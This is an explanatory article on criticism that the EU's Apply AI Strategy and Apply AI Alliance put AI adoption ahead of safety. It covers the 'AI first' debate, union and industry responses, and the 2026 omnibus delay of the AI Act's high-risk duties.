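# Criticism that the EU's Apply AI Strategy and Apply AI Alliance favour adoption over safety

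## What are the Apply AI Strategy and the Apply AI Alliance, and where did they come from?

On 8 October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on getting European companies and public bodies to use more artificial intelligence (AI). With the strategy, the Commission turned an older discussion forum, the European AI Alliance, into the Apply AI Alliance, where outsiders can talk to officials about using AI. Critics say that both put the spread of AI ahead of protection from its harms. Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI, objects in *Apply AI* (2026) that if using AI is the default, those who doubt it have to prove their case. By contrast, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil-society groups, backed the strategy in January 2026 and called for swift action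 on deployment in its press release, *Apply AI Strategy* (2026).

### A policy paper beside a law

The strategy is a "communication", a document in which the Commission tells the European Parliament and the Council (the governments of the member states) what it plans to do, fund or propose. A communication cannot create or remove a legal duty. That requires legislation, and for a law like the AI Act the Parliament and the Council must both agree. *Apply AI* (2025), by lawyers at Lewis Silkin, notes that the Commission chose to promote deployment here rather than propose further AI legislation.

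The legal duties sit in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. How much a company has to do under it depends mostly on what its system is for, and the Commission, on its *AI Act* page, distinguishes four levels of risk. At the top are nine practices that the Act bans outright, among them social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in school. (Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, starts in December 2026. Legislators added it through the AI omnibus, the 2026 amendment of the Act.)

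The next category is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams, helps decide who gets a loan or keeps critical infrastructure safe. Companies may sell and use these only under strict duties, such as managing risks, keeping documentation and making sure that a person can oversee the system. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine or looking at machine-made content. Other systems carry little or no obligation under the Act. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie today's chatbots. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises those models. It also promotes the use of AI and hosts the annual gatherings of the Apply AI Alliance.

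So a bank that follows the strategy's advice and buys an AI tool to score loan applicants has a high-risk system, with the same duties it would have had without the strategy. Without new legislation, the Commission can only make those duties easier for companies to understand and meet, and part of the strategy aims to do that.

### From the Draghi report to Apply AI

The policy behind Apply AI goes back to a report on the EU's competitiveness that the European Commission requested from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi delivered *The future of European competitiveness*, usually called the Draghi report, in September 2024. The Commission describes it as Draghi's "personal vision", so it was not binding.

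Draghi thought that Europe was behind both in making AI and in using it. He wrote that only 11% of EU companies had adopted AI, against a target of 75% for 2030. Of the foundation models (large models on which developers build other products) released since 2017, 73% came from the United States and 15% from China. Venture capitalists invested an estimated $8 billion in AI in the EU in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the US. Draghi also worried that industries in which Europe was still strong, such as cars and industrial robots, would lose their lead and their profits if they did not build AI into their products quickly enough.

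Draghi put some of the blame on EU digital rules. He called the ambitions of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, commendable, but thought that the laws' complexity and overlaps could hold back European developers and shut companies out of early innovations. He wrote that the EU faced an "unavoidable trade-off" between lighter rules that would encourage investment and stronger advance safeguards for fundamental rights and product safety, and he added the condition that lighter rules should not lower consumer standards. He wanted simpler rules, uniform application of the GDPR across the member states, an end to its overlaps with the AI Act, and a regular review of the main AI laws, perhaps every three years. He also wanted more use of "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under a regulator's supervision. Elsewhere in *The future of European competitiveness*, he proposed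 sparing small firms the digital rules that only large companies can follow.

Draghi was blunter in public, warning about the GDPR and the AI Act that "we are killing our companies", as the Italian news agency ANSA reported in *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024). ANSA also cited the report's count of some 100 EU technology laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks.

He proposed an "EU Vertical AI Priorities Plan" to address the slow uptake itself (a "vertical" is an application of AI to one industry). The EU would choose ten industries and fund AI models for each. Companies within an industry would contribute data to train the models, and competition authorities would not act against this cooperation. Participants would also get more freedom to experiment.

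The Commission next published the *AI Continent Action Plan*, a communication like Apply AI, on 9 April 2025. In it the Commission declared that the EU was determined to become "a leading AI continent" and observed that the key sectors of the economy had only just begun to adopt AI. The plan covered computing power, data, skills and adoption, and the Commission also promised to apply the AI Act in a clear, simple and innovation-friendly way. Apply AI develops the adoption part sector by sector.

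To prepare the Apply AI Strategy, the European Commission ran a public consultation and held 17 meetings with people from the sectors concerned. According to the strategy's annex, about 500 people attended an open meeting on mobility and transport, for instance, and about 25 attended an experts-only meeting on electronic communications.

The Apply AI Strategy kept almost all of the industries in Draghi's sectoral plan. Draghi's ten were cars and mobility, advanced manufacturing and robotics, energy, telecoms, agriculture, aerospace, defence, environmental forecasting, pharmaceuticals, and healthcare. The strategy's eleven sectors include essentially the same industries under different headings, and add the public sector and the cultural and media industries. Draghi had also called for a "Cloud and AI Development Act", and by October 2025 the Commission was referring to a forthcoming law of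 that name.

The strategy also differs from Draghi's plan, which was mainly about European firms building models together, with exemptions from competition rules as an inducement. The Commission does fund some model-building in Apply AI, and it wants manufacturers to pool data through trusted third parties, but it devotes much of the strategy to getting ordinary firms and public offices to use AI at all. It also states that nothing in the strategy affects EU antitrust or state-aid rules. Draghi had put sectoral priorities and lighter regulation in one package, whereas the Commission kept them in separate documents. It proposed changes to the AI Act in the AI omnibus, a month after the strategy, amid calls to pause parts of the law.

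### What is in the strategy

The Commission starts from the fact that only 13.5% of EU businesses, and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones, were using AI. It wants to raise those shares, make European industry more competitive, improve public services and reduce Europe's reliance on foreign technology. It recommends an "AI first policy", under which organisations would consider AI as a possible solution when they make strategic or policy decisions, while weighing its benefits and risks. The Commission is mobilising around EUR 1 billion for the measures from existing programmes, notably Horizon Europe (research), Digital Europe, EU4Health and Creative Europe.

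The 13.5% figure was for 2024, so it was already old when the strategy came out. Two months later Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, published the 2025 figure, which is still the latest for the whole EU. That year 19.95% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The share rose by about 6.5 percentage points in a year, and the strategy can have had very little to do with the rise. In 2021 the share was 7.7%, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

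The true rate at the end of 2026 is probably much higher. Statistics Finland, in *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), found a rise of 17 points in one year, from about 38%. That starting rate was nearly twice the EU average, so Finland's level is a poor guide to the rest of the Union, but the upward trend is clear enough. A Eurobarometer survey that The Brussels Times covered in *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) put use among small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms at 42%. Its question was broader than Eurostat's because it included "algorithmic management", software that helps to plan and monitor work and does not always involve AI. Most users described their use as limited and experimental.

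One of the strategy's three sets of measures consists of "sectoral flagships", which are projects for each of the eleven sectors. In healthcare, the Commission plans a network of screening centres that use AI to detect cancer and cardiovascular disease early. The centres are also meant to test the tools in real clinics and produce evidence on whether they work. In transport, the "Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities" initiative is meant to get self-driving vehicles into operation. Public administrations, including courts, get a shared toolbox of open-source and reusable AI software. The Commission may add more sectors, and names finance, tourism and e-commerce as possibilities.

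Another part of the strategy deals with problems that all sectors share. Small firms often think AI is too complicated or expensive, so the Commission has refocused its network of more than 250 European Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres that help companies with digital technology, as "Experience Centres for AI". The AI Office has since invited European providers to present their products to the hubs, in a *Call for Expression of Interest for European AI providers*. The Commission also offers workers training for particular sectors and jobs, and promises to monitor how AI affects the labour market. This part also includes the Frontier AI Initiative, which is meant to speed up work in Europe on the most capable models.

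The same part has a chapter on trust, which is mostly about complying with the AI Act. Companies had told the Commission that uncertainty and a lack of guidance were the biggest obstacles to implementing the Act and slowed the uptake of AI. The Commission's answer is a Service Desk with an online tool that helps companies check which duties apply to them, and guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and how the Act fits with other EU laws, such as those on machinery and transport. The Commission also noted that many member states had not yet appointed the national authorities meant to enforce the Act, and promised to step up its efforts on this.

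What remains is the "single governance mechanism", which consists mainly of the Alliance and a new AI Observatory.

### How the Alliance works, and what it replaced

The Apply AI Alliance began as the European AI Alliance, which the Commission set up in 2018 alongside an expert group that was to work out what "trustworthy AI" should mean. According to the Commission, comments from the alliance's community fed into that work, along with the experts' own input. After the group's mandate ended, the alliance's members continued to share good practice and help developers apply the group's requirements, using the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist developers can use to examine their own systems.

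Any individual or organisation may join the new Alliance. The Commission's *Apply AI Alliance* page lists companies, business and consumer associations, trade unions, universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and religious or philosophical organisations among the possible participants. Members can post opinions and papers, announce events and follow the Commission's news on AI.

An organisation that wants to be invited to the Commission's events must also sign up to the *Stakeholders' Catalogue*, which the Commission likens to its "phonebook". Individuals cannot sign up, and neither can organisations with headquarters outside Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). An American AI company can therefore join the Alliance and post there, but it cannot have its own entry in the catalogue. The Commission says on the Alliance's site that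 an entry does not guarantee an invitation.

Those who do get invited can attend workshops held each year by the Commission departments responsible for the various sectors, where they describe new uses of AI, obstacles to adopting it and measures that might help. The departments pass this on to the AI Office, which works with them on possible policies and presents the results at its annual gathering. In the strategy, the Commission also promised sectoral boards to discuss and monitor how it carries out the plan, and it advertised "direct access to policy makers" as a benefit of taking part. The Commission expected nearly 1,000 people at a larger event, the Apply AI Summit in Brussels in November 2026 (*Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe's AI innovation and uptake*).

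The Alliance has no formal power over any of this. The AI Board, a body of member-state representatives created by the AI Act, is still the main forum for discussion with national governments, and the Commission keeps it informed of what happens in the Alliance. The Commission intends to keep discussing regulation with companies and others mainly through the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme in which companies prepare early for the AI Act.

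The AI Observatory's task is to develop indicators of AI's impact in each sector, follow technical trends and changes in the labour market, and support the sectoral discussions. It will use official statistics on how many enterprises have adopted AI, along with existing data from Eurostat and the member states on AI's effects on society. The Commission intends to use the Observatory's monitoring to propose an EU target for public and private investment in AI.

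## What do critics object to in the strategy and its Alliance?

Most of the dispute over the strategy is about the words "AI first". The Commission's explanations of them do not all ask for the same thing. In the strategy, the Commission wants organisations "to integrate AI building on European solutions" while they evaluate the potential benefits and risks. In a factsheet, it encourages companies "to embrace AI while considering the risks". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was milder at the launch. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, she encouraged companies and public bodies "to always first consider AI solutions when making strategic decisions", and said this required careful thought about opportunities and risks. On the Alliance's transport page, however, the Commission wants companies to consider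 AI "as a primary solution to tackle challenges".

Setting out to integrate AI goes further than considering it, because a company that is only considering AI can still decide against it. Some supporters also took "AI first" in the stronger sense. In *EU will „AI first“ zum Leitmotiv machen* (2025), a press release from the German digital industry association Bitkom, board member Susanne Dehmel welcomed an important change of mindset. She expected AI to become an integral part of business, public administration and research.

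### The case against "AI first"

Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a digital policy think tank, made the main objection within two weeks of the launch. In Open Future's *Purpose, Not Power* (2025), he argued that the principle treats AI as inherently able to improve whatever it is used for. He feared that this would lead to "AI without purpose", where organisations buy the technology and then look for a problem to solve with it. He called the principle "simplistic" and possibly dangerous. He argued that policymakers should be willing to identify cases where AI is not appropriate, and should compare it with other digital tools, some of which cost much less.

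Dignum made a similar argument a year later. She wants every organisation to begin with what she calls Question Zero, which asks what the goal is, whom it serves and whether AI is a suitable way to reach it. She accepts that the Commission mentions weighing benefits and risks. Her objection is that a default also settles who has to do the arguing. Suppose a town hall wants to shorten its queues. Under an AI first policy, the official who proposes a chatbot is following the policy, and the colleague who would rather hire two more clerks has to explain why. Dignum thinks that a legal order based on European values should put that burden on whoever wants to deploy the system. (She quotes the strategy as asking for AI to be considered "whenever organisations make strategic or policy decisions". Those words are not in the strategy's text, but they are close to what Virkkunen said.)

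A reasonable reply is that most European firms were not using AI when the strategy came out, and a firm that has never considered AI has not asked Question Zero either. If "AI first" only means that firms should consider using AI and may decide against it, then Dignum and Virkkunen hold similar positions.

But the strategy gives organisations no guidance on when to do without AI. It contains toolboxes, training, demonstration projects and hubs that promote European products. In its conclusion, the Commission calls the strategy a blueprint for "the full adoption and integration of AI" in strategic sectors. The Commission also plans to revise the European Interoperability Framework, its guidance on making public administrations' digital services work together, to enable AI first policies. I think Tarkowski is right about this gap, at least in the strategy itself.

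The strategy contains safeguards, mostly for organisations that have already chosen AI. Hospitals are to get guidelines on testing a tool locally and monitoring it after they introduce it. For schools, the Commission promises to take account of the risks of generative AI and to update its ethical guidelines for teachers. Dignum wants public buyers to test a system's purpose and accountability before they pay for it. In the strategy's annexes, the Commission does promise model contract clauses for ethical, transparent and accountable use.

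For the riskiest uses, the AI Act already puts some of the burden on deployers, as Dignum wants. Certain deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and some banks and insurers, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must describe whom it will affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it. In November 2026 the Commission asked for comments on a draft template for these assessments. The requirement covers only part of Question Zero, because deployers do not have to show that AI is better than the alternatives. The EU has also delayed enforcement of key provisions of the Act, as Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reported.

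### Do the Dutch and Australian scandals support the critics?

Dignum cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt as examples of what follows "when automation precedes understanding". Both greatly harmed people on low incomes, but they went wrong in different ways.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and the model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications, but the system didn't show them the reasons for the scores. Where officials found even a small mistake, they often reclaimed the entire allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. They wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

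The model made discrimination worse and harder to see. But the ruinous repayments came from the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the courts accepted for years. Without needing a model, officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used.

From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided their yearly income in tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. The scheme did not involve AI in today's sense. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The formula gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, so an honest claimant seems to owe money. Recipients then had to disprove the debt,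 sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. The method was unlawful, and government lawyers had warned about it before the scheme began.

So neither scandal is much of an argument against considering AI first. The Australian government wanted to save money, and it could have done the same damage with a spreadsheet. The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt either, since its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The two cases are arguments against careless automation in general, especially when it enforces a harsh rule.

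They do support Dignum on a narrower point. Australian officials were clearly warned about the risk and went ahead anyway, so a request to weigh benefits and risks would probably not have stopped them, though an enforceable duty might have. The AI Act classifies software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits as high-risk, so a model like the Dutch one would face such duties once they apply.

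### What the unions want

IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, also makes enforceable duties its main demand. It welcomed in principle the EU's attempts to regulate AI, but said the strategy lacked binding rules and guarantees for workers. Its deputy general secretary, Isabelle Barthès, said of the planned AI Observatory, "Monitoring is not enough." The federation wants a directive on AI at work, which member states would have to write into their own laws. The directive would protect workers' data, guard against biased systems and settle who is responsible when AI informs a decision on hiring, performance or discipline.

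In the strategy, the Commission acknowledges concerns about job quality and displacement, and cites a finding that 67% of European workers said AI had helped them work faster. It promises to monitor the labour market, provide extra training for workers whose jobs are at risk, and hold an open dialogue with employers and unions, but none of these measures gives workers any rights.

A Commission communication cannot contain binding rules, so it is a little unfair to criticise the strategy for lacking them. The Commission can use a communication to announce a law, however, and the strategy mentions a coming Cloud and AI Development Act and a Biotech Act, but no law on AI at work. The AI Act already provides some protection by banning emotion recognition in the workplace and treating recruitment software as high-risk. There is less protection on liability than the unions might have expected a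 few years ago, because the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

The EESC took up part of the unions' case in its January 2026 opinion. It asked for an EU framework on algorithmic management that would require transparency and give workers a means of redress, while preserving flexibility for individual companies. It also called for a revised liability framework. But it welcomed the strategy as a whole and supported the AI first policy, provided that a human-centric approach was built in. The opinion passed by 212 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. Since the committee includes union and civil-society members, the vote suggests that organised labour and civil society mostly want to add to the strategy rather than reject it.

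### Energy and open-source models

Open Future also objected that the strategy was "silent" on sustainability, which it called troubling given how much energy large models consume. But the strategy is not silent on it. In the energy chapter, the Commission states that advanced AI uses a lot of energy, notably in data centres, and promises to address data centres' efficiency in a separate roadmap and in the Cloud and AI Development Act. It also promises to request common standards for reporting how much energy AI systems and general-purpose models use, with a target date of late 2026.

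Tarkowski's underlying complaint holds up better. He wants the EU to question the growth of data centres, whereas the Commission mainly wants to ensure there is enough energy to develop AI. Virkkunen told Axios in June 2026 that growth in technology had to be sustainable, and said in the same answer that Europe would need three times as many data centres in the coming years. More efficient data centres could still use more energy in total if Europe builds that many.

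Open Future was much happier with the Frontier AI Initiative. Tarkowski thought that Europe had been paying for computing power without being clear about what it was for, and that building open models was one of the best uses for it. Such models could make public bodies less dependent on the dominant AI companies. But he worried that usable European models would take time to arrive, and that public bodies and firms might well buy finished products from those same companies in the meantime. He wanted the Commission to prevent this by giving explicit priority to open-source systems, for instance in public procurement.

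Dignum has the same concern about the strategy's preference for European products. A system may run on a server in Europe and still depend on foreign infrastructure and on a model that only the supplier can inspect. For her, sovereignty means being able to inspect, adapt and replace the system. The Commission does favour European open-source tools for the public sector, but less firmly elsewhere.

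### The opposite complaint

Some in the AI industry thought the Commission had done too little to promote AI. The European AI Forum (2025), an umbrella group of 13 national AI associations, agreed with the strategy's aims and diagnosis but said it lacked clear measures, an overall vision and coordination with other EU digital policy. Its president, Daniel Abbou, said there was no shortage of strategy papers and wanted binding targets so that the AI Observatory would do more than observe. The forum also called for faster public tenders.

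The Commission lists about 70 actions in the annexes, nearly all with a target quarter or year, so the charge that there are no clear measures goes too far. But many of the actions begin with "support", "foster" or "facilitate", and the list gives almost no figures for what they should achieve, so it would be hard to say in 2028 whether the agri-food platform, for example, had worked.

Tarkowski also found the strategy vague. He thought the sectoral flagships read more like aspirations than evidence-based policies, and pointed out that they rely on the EU's "data spaces", shared pools of industry data that had not delivered after five years. To fix this, Abbou wants binding targets for the EU, while Tarkowski wants criteria for when AI is worth using. A binding target for adoption would worsen the problem Dignum raised, because an office that had sensibly decided against AI would count as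 a failure.

### Who is heard in the Alliance?

If the strategy leaves so much open, it matters who gets to fill in the details. industriAll Europe insisted that unions must play a key role in the Alliance. The EESC asked for balanced representation and for the formal, systematic involvement of unions, employers, civil society and small firms. (It also wanted this to be quick, without new administrative layers, which may be hard to combine with the rest.)

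The Alliance is officially open to all of these groups, and the Commission says on its page about the forum that it wants "to listen to as many voices as possible". At the launch, Virkkunen first described the Alliance as bringing together "policymakers and industry leaders", and then mentioned stakeholders from different sectors.

According to the annexes, nine of the 17 sectoral meetings that the Commission held while preparing the strategy were open to all, and the one on the public sector drew around 800 people. The other eight were for experts only. Manufacturing employs 30 million people in the EU, but the Commission held no open meeting on it, only two expert meetings with about 25 experts in total. Robotics and defence had no open meeting either. The Commission does not name the experts, so some may have come from unions. It also invited representatives of employees and consumers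 to a meeting with chief executives in July 2025, which had about 20 participants and did not cover manufacturing.

It is hard to judge whether the Alliance has done better. The Commission appears to have published no breakdown of the Alliance's members by companies, unions and civil-society groups, and no list of who sits on the promised sectoral boards. It picks people to invite from the Stakeholders' Catalogue, which it runs as a private group. AI4Europe's *European AI Alliance*, a page on an EU-funded AI platform, put the old alliance's membership at over 4,000, but that total doesn't show whether the membership was balanced.

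The AI Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests in its Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board. No such requirement applies to the Alliance. The forum therefore gives critics of the strategy another way to reach the Commission and the board. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that the forum's co-chair briefed the board in November 2026.

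Even a perfectly balanced Alliance would spend much of its time on how to increase adoption, because the Commission asks its members about that. On the Alliance's site, the Commission says that it works with stakeholders "such as companies" on obstacles like high costs and a lack of usable data. A union could argue at a workshop on these obstacles that a certain system should not be in a factory at all, but that argument would be off topic.

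The Apply AI Summit in Brussels on 17 November 2026 had a similar slant. On its event page, *Apply AI Summit*, the European Commission gave the purpose as accelerating the use of AI in strategic industries, and named industry representatives, policymakers and startups as participants. Dignum had complained that the draft agenda contained only one parallel session each on the AI Act, the workforce and safety. Her count is correct. The draft had 16 parallel sessions, and the one on the Act was titled "The AI Act and innovation".

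I would not read much into the count, because healthcare, energy and defence also had one session each. The draft timetable is more awkward because it put the workforce and AI safety sessions in the same 45 minutes, so nobody could attend both in person. Virkkunen's keynote and the startup awards had a slot to themselves. Afterwards the Commission reported "a broad range of participants" but did not say how many came from unions or civil society.

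Two weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, received a blueprint for industrial AI from Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom the Commission had appointed as special envoy in June. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports the blueprint's principles, which are that AI must preserve human agency, deliver real value and shared prosperity, and serve people. Tarkowski would be unlikely to object to these principles, but von der Leyen also said that European innovation "must reach our hospitals, factories and farms in months", with people "at the centre of every decision we take". That would give a hospital little time to find out whether it needs a system, test it on its own patients and train its staff. Snabe's recommendations for going faster included simpler rules, and the Commission has said it will review them.

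## Did the campaign to pause the AI Act bear the critics out?

Before Snabe wrote his blueprint, the EU had already given companies more time to comply with its AI rules. The AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the AI omnibus took effect and postponed them by 16 months for uses such as hiring and welfare, and by a year for AI built into products.

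The best defence of the strategy is that the AI Act, a binding law, supplies the safeguards, so the Commission can promote AI in the strategy without saying much about them. The delay weakens that defence if AI systems come into use years before the safeguards apply.

### How "no pause" became a pause

Governments asked for a delay before companies did so in their best-known letter. At a ministers' meeting in early June 2025, Poland raised the idea of a pause and the Czech Republic called for one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. That month the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed for compliance were not ready, as MLex reported in *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

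Also in June, the Commission was consulting the public on the future Apply AI Strategy. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, replied with *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (2025). The association asked the Commission to postpone AI Act requirements, especially where technical standards were late, and to give companies time to correct good-faith mistakes before fining them. It also asked that companies be allowed to decide how far a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data, could replace the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment.

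The chief executives followed on 3 July with an open letter urging the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations began. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported 46 signatories, from companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. Most of these firms use AI more than they sell it, and they complained partly about adoption, saying that the EU's complex rules would make it harder for firms in every industry to use AI widely enough to compete globally. Kroet's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025) explained that they wanted to pause both the high-risk duties and those on general-purpose models, which were due to begin a month later.

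The Commission refused the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). Regnier pointed out that the deadlines were in a legal text, though the Commission could propose to change that text.

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals, mostly academics, wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners to oppose any delay. Open Future and the European Public Service Union both signed. The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from the digital-rights network EDRi, argued that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. The signatories were especially annoyed by the argument about missing standards, because they thought industry was mainly responsible for the standards being late.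 They also complained that the Commission had not yet set up the AI Act's Advisory Forum.

Draghi sided with those seeking a pause in a speech on 16 September, a year after his report. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he said the first rules, including the bans, had caused no major complications, but he wanted the high-risk stage "paused until we better understand the drawbacks". He did not say for how long. He also wanted enforcement to rest on "ex post assessment", or judging AI after its release. That would be a bigger change than a pause, since most of the high-risk duties apply before anyone uses the system.

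Bertuzzi (2025), in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*, noted that EU talks on a delay were already under way. By 29 September, there was a proposal to postpone enforcement of the high-risk rules by up to a year, according to the SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2025). The Commission published the Apply AI Strategy nine days later.

### Help with the rules, then more time

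The strategy itself addressed uncertainty about the AI Act by offering help with compliance. Besides opening the Service Desk, the Commission planned to publish its two promised sets of guidelines in the first quarter of 2026, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025). That would have given companies four to seven months to use them before the August deadline.

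On 19 November 2025, six weeks after the strategy, the Commission proposed the delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than set final dates. On 7 May 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed to drop the readiness condition and keep the final dates. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July.

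| Rule | Original start | Start under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, loans and welfare benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

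The chief executives therefore got a delay of 12 to 16 months instead of two years, and no pause for general-purpose models. CCIA Europe did fairly well on impact assessments, since an organisation may now refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already meets a requirement of the fundamental rights assessment. But the association had opposed exemptions based on company size, and the legislators extended several small-firm concessions to companies with up to 750 employees.

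Some of the other changes soften the Act permanently. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. In the preamble, the legislators add that the AI Board should adopt recommendations on AI literacy while the Apply AI Alliance hosts a wider discussion, which creates a small but direct link between the Alliance and the weaker duty.

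Under the law, the high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They object that workers have to wait for requirements that have not been written yet, and that technical standards cannot replace legal protection in the meantime.

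On paper the gap is small, because the new machinery requirements must apply by the same date as the rules for other products and must give a consistent level of protection. Ståhl and Romani also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could one day exclude AI-supported braking. The definition legislators adopted clearly includes it, because an emergency brake is meant to prevent injury.

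Not every change favours industry. The AI Office gains powers to inspect premises, demand access to systems and fine companies. These powers cover AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms. The new ban covers tools made to produce abusive images and general tools that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use such a tool to produce abusive images.

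### Were the reasons for the delay good enough?

The Commission's case depended heavily on standards. For example, the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate but does not give a percentage. A harmonised standard sets out how to test accuracy and what to document, and authorities presume that a company that follows it complies with the law. Without a standard, a company has to work out its own method and may learn only later that an authority disagrees.

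In the law's preamble, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late standards, late guidance and the late appointment of national authorities. They argue that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably. The Commission estimated that the whole digital package, which also covers data law, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

This argument is serious, because a duty does little good if companies don't know how to meet it and no authority can check. But the Commission was responsible for the guidance, and the member states were responsible for appointing the authorities. The EU institutions and governments responded to missing their own deadlines by postponing everyone else's. In the meantime, the people whom the systems assess carry the risk, though they had no part in the missed deadlines.

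Nine organisations made a broader case against the law in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), published in June before the Parliament voted. They argued that the Commission should have paid for guidance and enforcement instead of reopening the Act, and that it had relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry without a robust impact assessment. They worried most about the precedent, because if companies can get safeguards reopened before those safeguards take effect, the start date of every digital law becomes another chance to lobby.

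The nine groups also recorded some successes. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring makers to publicly register systems that are used in a high-risk area but that the makers themselves judge not to be high-risk. The legislators kept the requirement, but makers no longer have to enter the reasons for their judgement or the countries where they sell the system. The groups accepted that the harms behind the new ban were severe, but thought the legislators had rushed it through when the Act already had a yearly procedure for adding bans.

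Some critics thought the law had changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026), Stan found the same split over the EU's wider deregulation drive. Industry called it too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

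Lawyers at White & Case support part of Raposo's description. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they advise companies that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". For new systems, then, the omnibus is mostly a postponement, and "rollback", the word in the nine organisations' title, is too strong. "Rollback" is a better description for systems that organisations start using before the new dates.

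### A city buys a system for benefit claims

Suppose that in January 2027 a city starts using an AI system that scores claims for housing benefit and recommends which to approve. The AI Act lists this as a high-risk use. Several protections bind the city from the first day:

- The AI Act's bans apply. The city may not, for instance, score claimants on unrelated social behaviour and treat them worse because of it.
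- The city has to support AI literacy among the staff who use the system.
- If claimants apply through a chatbot, it must be clear to them that they are dealing with a machine.
- Under the GDPR, the city must assess the risks to claimants' data beforehand. It generally cannot leave the decision entirely to software unless a law allows this and protects the claimants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the person deciding relies on it heavily.
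- Equality law and national administrative law still apply, so claimants can normally ask for reasons and appeal.

The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet:

- The supplier does not have to manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation or design it so that a person can oversee it.
- The city does not have to assign trained people to oversee the system, or tell claimants that a high-risk system helped to decide their case.
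- The city does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

(The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. The legislators did not postpone that article, but they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a claimant could use it in 2027.)

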